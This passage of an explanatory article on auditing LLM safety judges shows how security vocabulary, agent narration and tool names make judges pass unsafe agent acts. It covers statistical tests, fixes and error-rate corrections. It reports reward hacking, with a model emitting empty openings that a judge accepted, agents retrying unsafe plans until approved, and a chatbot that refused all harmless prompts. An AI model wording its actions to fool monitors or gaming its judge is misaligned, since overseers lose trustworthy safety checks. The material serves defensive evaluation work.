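The average vocabulary effect of 0.145 combines two very different changes, 4 points for safe behaviour and 25 points for unsafe behaviour. The second should worry a safety tester, because with security vocabulary the judge passes 90 of the 200 unsafe acts instead of 40. This is easy to miss in the averages, which look fairly reassuring because behaviour matters about four times as much as vocabulary.

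The judge had already called 180 of the 200 safe acts safe, so that share could rise by at most 10 points. The small change for safe behaviour therefore doesn't show that the words have little influence there. If the judge scored records from 1 to 10, the tester could see whether the words also raised scores that were already well above the cut-off.

Accuracy shows the same problem in another way. A judge that treated security words as a sign of safety would be right about safe acts in security vocabulary and unsafe acts in plain words. On these records, where vocabulary and behaviour agree, the example judge's accuracy is

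(0.94 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.87

On the other two versions, where they conflict, its accuracy is

(0.90 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.725

The 14.5-point gap always equals the average vocabulary effect, so it is not independent evidence. But a developer who tested only on matching records would report 87% accuracy and never see that the judge catches only 55% of unsafe acts described in security vocabulary.

A tester should also report the results for safe and unsafe records separately. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct outputs but fewer than 25% of the incorrect ones.

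### McNemar's test

The judge assessed the same 200 unsafe acts in both wordings, so the tester can compare the two verdicts on each act. In the example, the verdicts change as follows.

| Verdict on the unsafe act in plain words | "Safe" in security vocabulary | "Unsafe" in security vocabulary | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Safe" | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| "Unsafe" | 54 | 106 | 160 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

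When the acts were described in plain words, the judge correctly called 160 of the 200 unsafe. With security vocabulary, it called 54 of those 160 "safe", a flip rate of 33.75%. Another 4 acts changed from "safe" to "unsafe". The net change is 50 out of 200, or the 25 points in the earlier table.

McNemar's test ignores the 142 acts whose verdict stayed the same and considers only the 58 that moved. If the vocabulary made no difference, each of these moves would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 4 is then

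p = 2 × [C(58,0) + C(58,1) + C(58,2) + C(58,3) + C(58,4)] / 2⁵⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

where C(58,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 58 moves. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this result. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 32 points.

The test needs the paired verdicts, not just the overall shares. For safe behaviour, the number of acts judged safe rose from 180 to 188. If eight verdicts moved to "safe" and none moved back, p is 0.008. If 14 moved to "safe" and six moved back, the shares are the same but p is 0.12, which is weak evidence of any effect.

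Noise alone produces a flip rate above zero, so if a second run of the plain versions turned 5 of the 160 correct verdicts into "safe", the tester should compare the 33.75% flip rate with about 3%. McNemar's test, by contrast, counts changes in both directions, which noise should produce in roughly equal numbers.

A cue can also make a judge less stable without clearly pushing it in one direction. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the ethical reflection flipped significantly more of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts than repetition did (14 against none). Verdicts moved towards "safe" 14 times and towards "unsafe" 5 times, but this imbalance fell just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (McNemar's test, p = 0.064).

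Detecting a smaller effect takes more scenarios. Five flips in one direction and none in the other give p = 0.06, so at least six are needed for p < 0.05. If the true flip rate were 2%, a tester would need about 300 correctly judged unsafe acts to expect six flips, and could expect about three from the 160 in the example.

Testing many wordings and criteria also makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. Zhou and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which raises the p-values to allow for this. Adding the ethical reflection moved 10 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts towards "safe" and one towards "unsafe", which gives p = 0.012. After the correction for nine added texts, p rose to 0.070.

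The tester also needs an interval for the difference between the two vocabulary effects, which is 21 points in the example (25 minus 4). The easiest way to get one is a bootstrap. A program draws 200 scenarios at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program should keep each scenario's four verdicts together, since verdicts on the same scenario tend to be similar.

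### Changing the criterion

Asking the judge different questions about the same records can help show why the words affect it. Besides "is this behaviour safe?", the tester asks "is this behaviour risky?" and "is this record clearly written?". A pairwise judge would choose the safer, riskier or clearer record. The table gives predictions based on the candidate causes discussed earlier, not experimental results.

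| "Safe?" | "Risky?" | "Clearly written?" | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More often yes | Less often yes | No change | The words make the act itself seem less dangerous, through a learned correlation or trust in the text's claims |
| More often yes | Less often yes | More often yes | The words create a good general impression |
| More often yes | More often yes | No change | The judge matches the words to the subject of the question, since "encrypted" relates to both safety and risk |
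| More often yes | No change | No change | The judge matches the words to "safe" in particular, or reads "safe" as "secure" |

The control wordings narrow down the explanation further. For the pattern in the first row, for instance, the tester can check the records with security words in team names. A similar effect there is better evidence for a learned correlation than for trust in what the text claims. For the last row, the tester can also ask the judge "did the agent cause damage?" If "encrypted" makes the judge answer "no" more often, ambiguity in the word "safe" doesn't fully explain the effect.

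These comparisons are valid only if the judge answers the question it is given. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports that many widely used judges do not apply their rubrics faithfully. The crossed test can check for this, because the behaviour effect should change with the question. In the example, the effect should be about +0.6 for "safe", about −0.6 for "risky" and close to zero for "clearly written". A judge that rates the records of unsafe acts as badly written is probably still assessing safety, or its general impression of the agent.

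### When a language model rewrites the records

Hand-written edits suit short, invented records. In real agent records the wording varies throughout, so a tester may prefer to have a language model rewrite them in plain words or in security vocabulary. But language models usually change more than instructed.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to make these reviews start with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, almost certainly because of the corrected spelling, but someone comparing only the two scores would attribute the rise to the new first letter.

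Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original state. In this example, the second rewrite started with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as it should. Applied to security vocabulary, the estimate for a record originally in plain words is

effect = J(Re(y, security)) − J(Re(Re(y, security), plain))

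and for a record originally in security vocabulary it is

effect = J(Re(Re(y, plain), security)) − J(Re(y, plain))

Here y is the original record, Re(y, w) is the language model's rewrite of y into wording w, and J is the judge's score. The tester averages the effect over all records.

When Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it. For real reward models, simply comparing the scores of long and short answers suggested a much larger effect of length than rewriting twice did. Rewriting about 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60.

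The two averages can differ because adding a feature to texts that lack it can have a different effect than removing it from texts that have it. A tester who wants to know what happens when agents start using security words should look at unsafe records that were originally written in plain words.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions, and security vocabulary could violate both. One assumption is that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. But a model asked to add security vocabulary might invent a protective step, such as making an encrypted copy before the deletion, while a model asked for plain words has no reason to. The second rewrite might not remove the invented step. The other assumption is that unintended changes add the same amount to the score whatever the wording. This is doubtful for "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts,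 because a small improvement in style changes the verdict only when a record is close to the cut-off. Graded scores are therefore preferable here.

Human annotators therefore still have to compare the two rewrites and confirm that the agent did the same thing in both.

### Google's guidance on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published more general advice on testing judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes. It has three parts:

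- Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. Large variation suggests that the rubric is too ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using measures that correct for chance agreement. Otherwise a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test items are acceptable.
- Use several judges. Separate judges can each assess one criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, and at least two different models should assess each output.

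The crossed test already includes repeat runs. Using one judge per criterion would be a useful addition, because Google recommends it to stop polished writing from raising scores on unrelated criteria. A tester could run the 800 records through a judge that assesses only safety and through one that assesses all the criteria at once, then compare the vocabulary effects.

The guidance as Lagonsin reports it would not replace a crossed test, because none of its three checks changes the wording while keeping the behaviour the same. A judge that consistently favoured the word "encrypted" could pass all three if the other judges shared its bias.

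### Limits of the test

A crossed test measures the effect of particular words on one version of one judge. The controls and changes of criterion can rule out some explanations for that effect but cannot fully establish its cause. Asking the judge for its reasons is not a reliable way to find the cause either. *The Stability Trap* (2026) argues that a judge can give the same verdict every time while its stated reasons vary.

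Even if none of the 160 correct verdicts had flipped, the true flip rate could still be almost 2%. The security words in the request may also weaken the measured effect.

Nor does the test show how many unsafe acts a judge will miss in practice, because that depends on how often unsafe records contain security vocabulary. If the shares from the example carried over and 10% of unsafe records contained it, the judge would miss

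0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.225

or 22.5% of them, compared with 20% if none did. If every unsafe record contained it, the judge would miss 45%. To choose between these figures, a tester would have to count the words in real agent records.

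## Reducing the effect, and using scores that still contain it

If a crossed test shows that security vocabulary shifts a judge's verdicts, the tester can change the questions the judge answers, the text it reads or how it learns to judge. Researchers have tried several such changes for other surface cues, but apparently none for security vocabulary, so the tester should repeat the crossed test after each change and check that the judge still responds to behaviour.

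### Asking narrower questions

A tester can replace the question "is this behaviour safe?" with factual ones, such as "did the agent delete any files?" and "did the owner approve the deletion beforehand?", and have a program apply a fixed rule to the answers. The word "encrypted" has no obvious bearing on either question, so it should affect the answers less.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used this idea at OpenAI to train chatbots. They split a safety policy into true-or-false statements about a reply, for example that it contains a short apology, says it can't comply, criticises the user or provides at least part of what the user asked for. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and rules rank the combinations. When the chatbot should refuse, a refusal with a brief apology ranks highest, and any reply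 containing forbidden content ranks lowest. An apology still affects the ranking, but only through the statement about apologies.

The probabilities enter the training reward as a weighted sum:

total reward = score from the ordinary reward model + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here φᵢ is the estimated probability of a statement and wᵢ is its weight. The team fitted the weights so that the total reward ranks replies as the rules require.

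Human evaluators compared the resulting rule-based chatbot with one trained on human safety ratings. The rule-based chatbot made fewer unnecessary refusals but gave slightly more unsafe replies. It avoided unnecessary refusals in 97.0% of cases and unsafe content in 97.3%, compared with 84.7% and 100% for the other chatbot. The F1 score, which combines the two shares, was 97.1 for the rule-based chatbot and 91.7 for the other. The experiment measured the chatbots' behaviour, but not how much wording influenced the model that graded them.

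Narrow questions also need a capable judge. The largest grading model that Mu and colleagues tested answered 94% of them correctly, and the smallest 44%. The team measured this on labelled replies that they had also used to tune the prompts. Errors add up when a verdict depends on several answers. If three answers are each right 94% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 83% of the time.

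More recent evidence on splitting the criterion is mixed. In the comparison of jailbreak evaluators described earlier, the most accurate method divides each harmful request into smaller questions. Soumik tested ways of reducing bias in general quality judging and found no significant gain from using only a rubric of five criteria, including accuracy and clarity. Combining the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and both orders of presentation raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points, but step-by-step reasoning alone raised it by 7.3. The rubric's criteria were broad, though, and the judge's choice of winner did not have to follow its scores. Applying a fixed rule to factual answers prevents that kind of mismatch.

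Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that judges may be better suited to detecting clear, surface-level safety signals than to assessing behaviour that depends on context. This is a reason to ask simple questions, but also to choose them carefully, because the easiest ones are often about wording. For example, "Does the record mention encryption?" has a clear answer, but that answer doesn't show what the agent did.

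The questions also have to cover the unsafe actions an agent might take. An agent that got approval, deleted the right files and then sent customer data to a stranger would pass both questions about the deletion. Adding "did the agent do anything else unsafe?" would catch this, but it brings back the broad criterion. Vocabulary can still influence the answer to a narrow question, for instance if a judge takes "authenticated session" to mean that the owner approved. Running the crossed test on each question separately would at least show where this happens.

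### Restating the record in neutral words

A tester can also have another language model restate each record in plain words before the judge reads it, so the judge can't respond to security words in the original. "In the authenticated session on the encrypted database, the agent deleted the backups without asking the owner" would become "The agent deleted the backups. It did not ask the owner."

The closest evidence concerns self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own replies. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested whether this is partly due to style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both replies in each pair in the same style. Rewriting both in a humorous style lowered the self-preference score from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.0% to 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. The remaining bias may have come from the content of the replies, which the rewriting was meant to preserve. Neutral restatement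 could likewise leave part of a vocabulary effect if the rewriter keeps some of the words.

On 30 pairs of answers with the same content, four of the five judges that Soumik tested chose the version with headings and bullet points 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A simple program can remove this formatting with little risk of changing the content. Removing vocabulary is riskier, because deleting "encrypted" from "the agent encrypted the backup" removes part of what the agent did.

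A language model can recognise that difference, but it can also lose facts. If it shortened the example to "The agent cleared some files during a database session", it would leave out that the files were backups and that the agent had not asked. The rewriter may also share the judge's bias and describe an act more mildly because the original sounded secure. One safeguard is to judge both the original and the restatement, and send the record to a person whenever the verdicts differ. This would not catch an error that affects both verdicts, so people should also compare a sample of the restatements with the originals.

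### Hiding the agent's account of itself

For agents, a simpler option is to show the judge only the action log, so the agent's stated reasoning cannot influence the verdict. *Gaming the Judge* reported this influence on verdicts about task success. No published experiment seems to have measured how much removing the reasoning would improve safety verdicts.

A tester could also replace a suggestive tool name in the log, such as "secure_cleanup", with "tool_3" and add a plain description of what the tool does. Someone has to check that description, because the tool's documentation may use the same vocabulary as its name.

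Hiding the narration can also remove evidence, such as the agent's statement that the owner agreed to the deletion, and the judge could then wrongly call the deletion unsafe. False narration is itself a safety problem, and a judge can't detect it without reading the narration. The tester could therefore ask for a verdict on the log first, then ask separately whether the narration matches the log. Only the verdict on the log should count as the verdict on the act, unless the narration supplies a missing fact that someone can verify.

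### Training on pairs that separate wording from behaviour

Developers who can train their own judge have another option. A reward model gives each reply a score s, and the usual training method treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of which reply people prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Ordinary pairs of replies differ in many ways at once, so a reward model can learn to reward a difference that accompanies quality but isn't part of it. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add pairs that make this harder. In some, a language model has made one answer better or worse in a single respect, such as factual accuracy, and the better version is labelled as preferred. In others, the pair is labelled a tie, which pushes the preference probability towards 0.5 and the two scores towards each other.

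Crome, a method for training reward models, creates ties by keeping two existing answers and replacing their question with an unrelated one. Neither answer now addresses the question, so the model should learn to ignore the remaining differences between them, without anyone having to list the surface cues in advance. Compared with standard training, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% overall and 13.2% in its safety category. But as the audit of public datasets showed, surface features predict many of RewardBench's labels, so higher accuracy there is not direct evidence of resistance to cues. Crome's improvement on reWordBench, which tests reward models with reworded inputs, is more relevant.

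Unrelated questions are a poor source of ties for a safety judge. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous even when the question is about the weather, so labelling them as equal to a harmless reply would train the judge to ignore a real difference in safety. Pairs built like those in the crossed test would be a better source, because they include ties between two wordings of the same act. The developer would then need to test the judge on scenarios and security words that were not used in training.

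In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that such training carries over to new wording. They studied judges that check an answer against a reference solution, and found that many accepted replies that contained only an opening phrase. To correct this, they cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentence, labelled them wrong, and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. A Qwen2.5-7B judge trained only on the existing examples accepted one empty opening 10.9% of the time on a general reasoning benchmark. A judge trained with the extra examples accepted it 2.0% of the time, although the training data did not contain that opening. The judge's agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts did not fall.

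This probably worked because the openings now appeared in both right and wrong answers, so they no longer predicted the label. A developer should aim for the same balance with security vocabulary, because adding only examples of unsafe acts described in secure-sounding words could teach the judge that such words signal danger.

Mu and colleagues' first attempt at training on human ratings produced a chatbot that refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score. An imbalance in the safety data caused this, even though those data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. For prompts that the chatbot should have answered, only a third of the data included a refusal with a low rating, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The team then added a low-rated refusal to the data for every harmless prompt, and the next chatbot no longer refused everything.

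Zhao and colleagues also tested remedies that need no training. Step-by-step reasoning and majority votes over repeated runs did not reliably help and sometimes made the fault worse. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a lot, since the judge can still compare an answer with a reference solution. A safety judge usually has no reference solution and must see the request to tell what the agent was allowed to do.

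### Correcting a rate for known errors

A tester who can't remove a judge's errors may still be able to allow for them. The correction applies to the share of unsafe items in a whole set, not to individual verdicts. It needs the judge's detection rate and its specificity, which is the share of safe items that it labels safe. The observed unsafe rate is made up of detected unsafe items and false alarms:

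observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Suppose that a judge has a detection rate of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, as the invented judge in the crossed test did for plain wording, and labels 30% of a model's records unsafe. The true rate is then

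(0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70 = 28.6%

The correction is small here because the missed unsafe records and the false alarms nearly cancel out. It would be much larger for a very safe model. If the judge labelled 12% of such a model's records unsafe, the true rate would be 2.9%, and most of the "unsafe" verdicts would be false alarms.

The detection rate and specificity are themselves estimates, which come from a sample that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. When the judge has assessed so many records that sampling error in the observed rate is negligible, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

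[(1 − t)² · s(1 − s)/m_safe + t² · d(1 − d)/m_unsafe] / (d + s − 1)²

where t is the true rate, d the detection rate, s the specificity, and m_safe and m_unsafe the numbers of labelled safe and unsafe items. With 100 labelled items of each kind, the 95% interval around 28.6% extends about 7 points either way. More judge verdicts won't narrow it, but more human labels will.

Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling a small pilot sample and then collecting more of whichever kind of item contributes more uncertainty. In this example, the best split of 200 labels is about 130 safe items and 70 unsafe ones. This reduces the uncertainty slightly, from plus or minus 6.8 points to plus or minus 6.5.

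The denominator, d + s − 1, is Youden's J, the measure of judge quality introduced earlier. As J approaches zero, the interval becomes very wide. If a judge is equally likely to label safe and unsafe items as unsafe, J is zero and no correction can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

### When two models write differently

The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and in the records it corrects. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of unsafe items changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an item is truly safe. A judge that responds to surface cues violates this condition.

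Suppose that a second model is exactly as unsafe as the first, at 28.6%, but writes in security vocabulary. In the crossed test, the judge's detection rate for that vocabulary was 0.55 and its specificity 0.94. It therefore labels

0.286 × 0.55 + 0.714 × 0.06 = 20%

of the second model's records unsafe. Correcting this with the error rates for plain wording gives

(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 14.3%

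The second model now appears half as unsafe as the first. The correction has widened a spurious gap of 10 points to 14.3. With the right error rates, the second model's corrected rate would have been 0.14 / 0.49, or 28.6%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known correct answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but both judges marked its answers much less accurately than Qwen's. The table gives the estimated difference between the models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

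| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Using the same error rates for both models gave a large estimated difference in the wrong direction, with an interval that excluded the true difference. Estimating error rates separately for each model removed this false confidence but left the intervals too wide to be useful.

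PPI++ uses the judge's verdicts differently. It starts from human labels on a sample of the model's own outputs and then adjusts their average:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The factor λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human labels. For a very poor judge, λ approaches zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but made its advantage about three times too large. PPI++ also needs new human labels for every model, so it saves less work than sharing one set of error rates across models.

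Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J, the difference between the two values, and the confidence interval for that difference. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using shared error rates, but shared rates can still give a wrong comparison when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the formula with shared error rates put Gemma behind by 5.7 or 8.9 points.

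None of these experiments concerns safety, but error rates also differ a great deal between kinds of safety data. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares seven safety judges on 35,508 replies to rewritten requests in Chinese. One judge wrongly flagged 3% of the safe replies and another 69%. Two kinds of rewritten request drew the most unsafe replies, and no judge detected more than 14% of those replies for one kind or 26% for the other. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a judge whose error rates vary with the type of response can change the ranking of whatever testers compare.

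A tester could split the records into plain and security-worded groups, estimate the judge's error rates separately for each, and apply the formula within each group. This requires enough human labels in both groups. It also requires the groups to capture the difference in wording that affects the judge's scores, and sorting records with a simple word list may not do that.

### Reporting precision and detection rate

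Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends that anyone reporting a harmful-response rate name the judge and give its precision and recall on human-labelled items from the same data. Precision is the share of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe responses that the judge detects. Gao also recommends reporting both the raw rate and the rate multiplied by the judge's precision.

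To show why, Gao compared four judges with the majority labels of three annotators on 596 replies from HarmBench, about 45% of which were harmful. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Detection rate | Replies labelled harmful | After multiplying by precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
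| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

Multiplying by precision works well for the trained classifier, which catches nearly everything but raises some false alarms. It makes the estimate slightly worse for the other three, which already report too little harm. As Gao notes, this correction does nothing about missed items. The reason is that the observed rate times precision equals the true rate times the detection rate, since both are the share of all items that are unsafe and detected. The full correction on the same data is therefore

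true rate = observed rate × precision / detection rate

For Phi-3.5-mini, that is 0.362 × 0.810 / 0.648, or 45%.

Precision also depends on how common unsafe records are, so it has to come from the same data. The judge in the earlier example, with a detection rate of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, has a precision of 76% when 28.6% of the records are unsafe. When only 5% are unsafe, the same judge has a precision of 30%.

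The three prompted judges in Gao's comparison are small open-weight models, and Gao did not tune their prompt, so their low detection rates are weak evidence about judges in general. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), by contrast, reports a judge with high detection rates but low precision. A human annotator checked this judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 855 pairs of replies from agents with and without memory. Depending on the kind of label, its detection rate was between 0.95 and 1.00 and its precision between 0.50 and 0.69, though it still agreed with the annotator 87% to 95% of the time.

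If a judge may respond to security vocabulary, the same figures should be reported separately for records with and without it. An overall detection rate of 0.70 could mean 0.70 for both groups, or 0.80 for records without the vocabulary and 0.55 for records with it.

### When the judge decides what is kept

Developers use judges to choose between outputs as well as to measure unsafe behaviour. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that first writes three to five safety constraints for its task, then generates several candidate outputs and combines and rewrites them to produce more. GPT-4o ranks all the candidates, and the agent uses the one that best balances effectiveness and safety, or stops if every candidate breaks the constraints.

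With GPT-4 as the agent, unsafe behaviour in simulated tasks fell from 22.2% to 7.0%. Wan and colleagues report that GPT-4o's assessments agreed with people's 92.5% of the time, but they do not appear to have tested whether wording affects its ranking. Candidates written under a list of safety constraints may well repeat the wording of those constraints. Another GPT-4 model did the final count of unsafe behaviour, so if both models were biased towards the same wording, part of the improvement could come from that bias rather than from safer behaviour.

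Selection changes the mix of outputs even when the judge's bias is moderate. In the crossed test, the invented judge passed 20% of unsafe acts in plain words and 45% of those in security vocabulary. If it screens 500 unsafe records of each kind, 100 plain ones and 225 security-worded ones pass. Security vocabulary then appears in

225 / (100 + 225) = 69%

of the unsafe records that remain, up from 50%. If a developer trained a model on the records that passed, and the model reproduced that mix, a second round of screening would raise the share to 84% and a third to 92%.

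Security vocabulary has little effect on safe records, since the judge passes 90% of the plain ones and 94% of those that contain it. Keeping only the records that pass can therefore reverse what the vocabulary indicates. Suppose that one record in ten is unsafe and that half of the safe records and half of the unsafe ones contain security vocabulary. Before screening, the vocabulary is unrelated to safety. Among the records that pass, 5.1% of the security-worded ones are unsafe, compared with 2.4% of the plain ones. A human reviewer with limited time should then check the security-worded records first.

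Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the chance that a judge makes at least one false positive in K independent attempts as 1 − (1 − f)^K, where f is its error rate per attempt. The same formula applies to an agent that keeps proposing unsafe plans until the judge approves one. For five attempts, it gives a 67% chance of approval for plans in plain words and 95% for plans in security vocabulary. The real figures may be lower, because a judge that rejects a plan once will often reject a similar one.

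Choosing the best of several outputs can turn a tiny preference into a large effect. If eight candidates are equally safe, each has a 50% chance of containing security vocabulary, and the judge always breaks ties in favour of that vocabulary, the winner will contain it 99.6% of the time. Real candidates usually differ in other ways, which weakens the effect.

The judge that made the selection can't measure what it missed. If it assesses the same records again, it will call almost all of them safe, because only records it already called safe remain. Entering an observed rate of zero and the original error rates into the correction formula gives a true rate of −14%, which is impossible. A tester needs human labels on the selected records, or at least a different judge with separately measured error rates.

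### Training against a judge

When a judge's verdicts serve as the reward in training, the model learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly. For example, in Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model compares replies and a chatbot learns from its preferences. The comparisons followed general principles, such as choosing the less harmful reply. Bai and colleagues, who developed the method, reported that chatbots trained too long this way could add boilerplate reassurance to their replies. Those models are now old, but this is what one would expect when a judge rewards a caring tone along with harmless content.

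Zhao and colleagues discovered the fault in their judges through a more extreme case. They were training a model to solve problems, with Qwen2.5-72B checking its answers against reference solutions. The model stopped solving the problems and wrote only short, empty openings, which the judge kept marking as correct. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), so anyone who read them could see that training had failed.

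A drift towards security vocabulary would be harder to notice, because the records would still describe complete actions. A developer could count security words in the model's outputs during training and investigate any sudden rise. The count can't show whether the model has become more careful or only sounds more careful, so people would also need to label the behaviour in a sample of records from before and after the rise.
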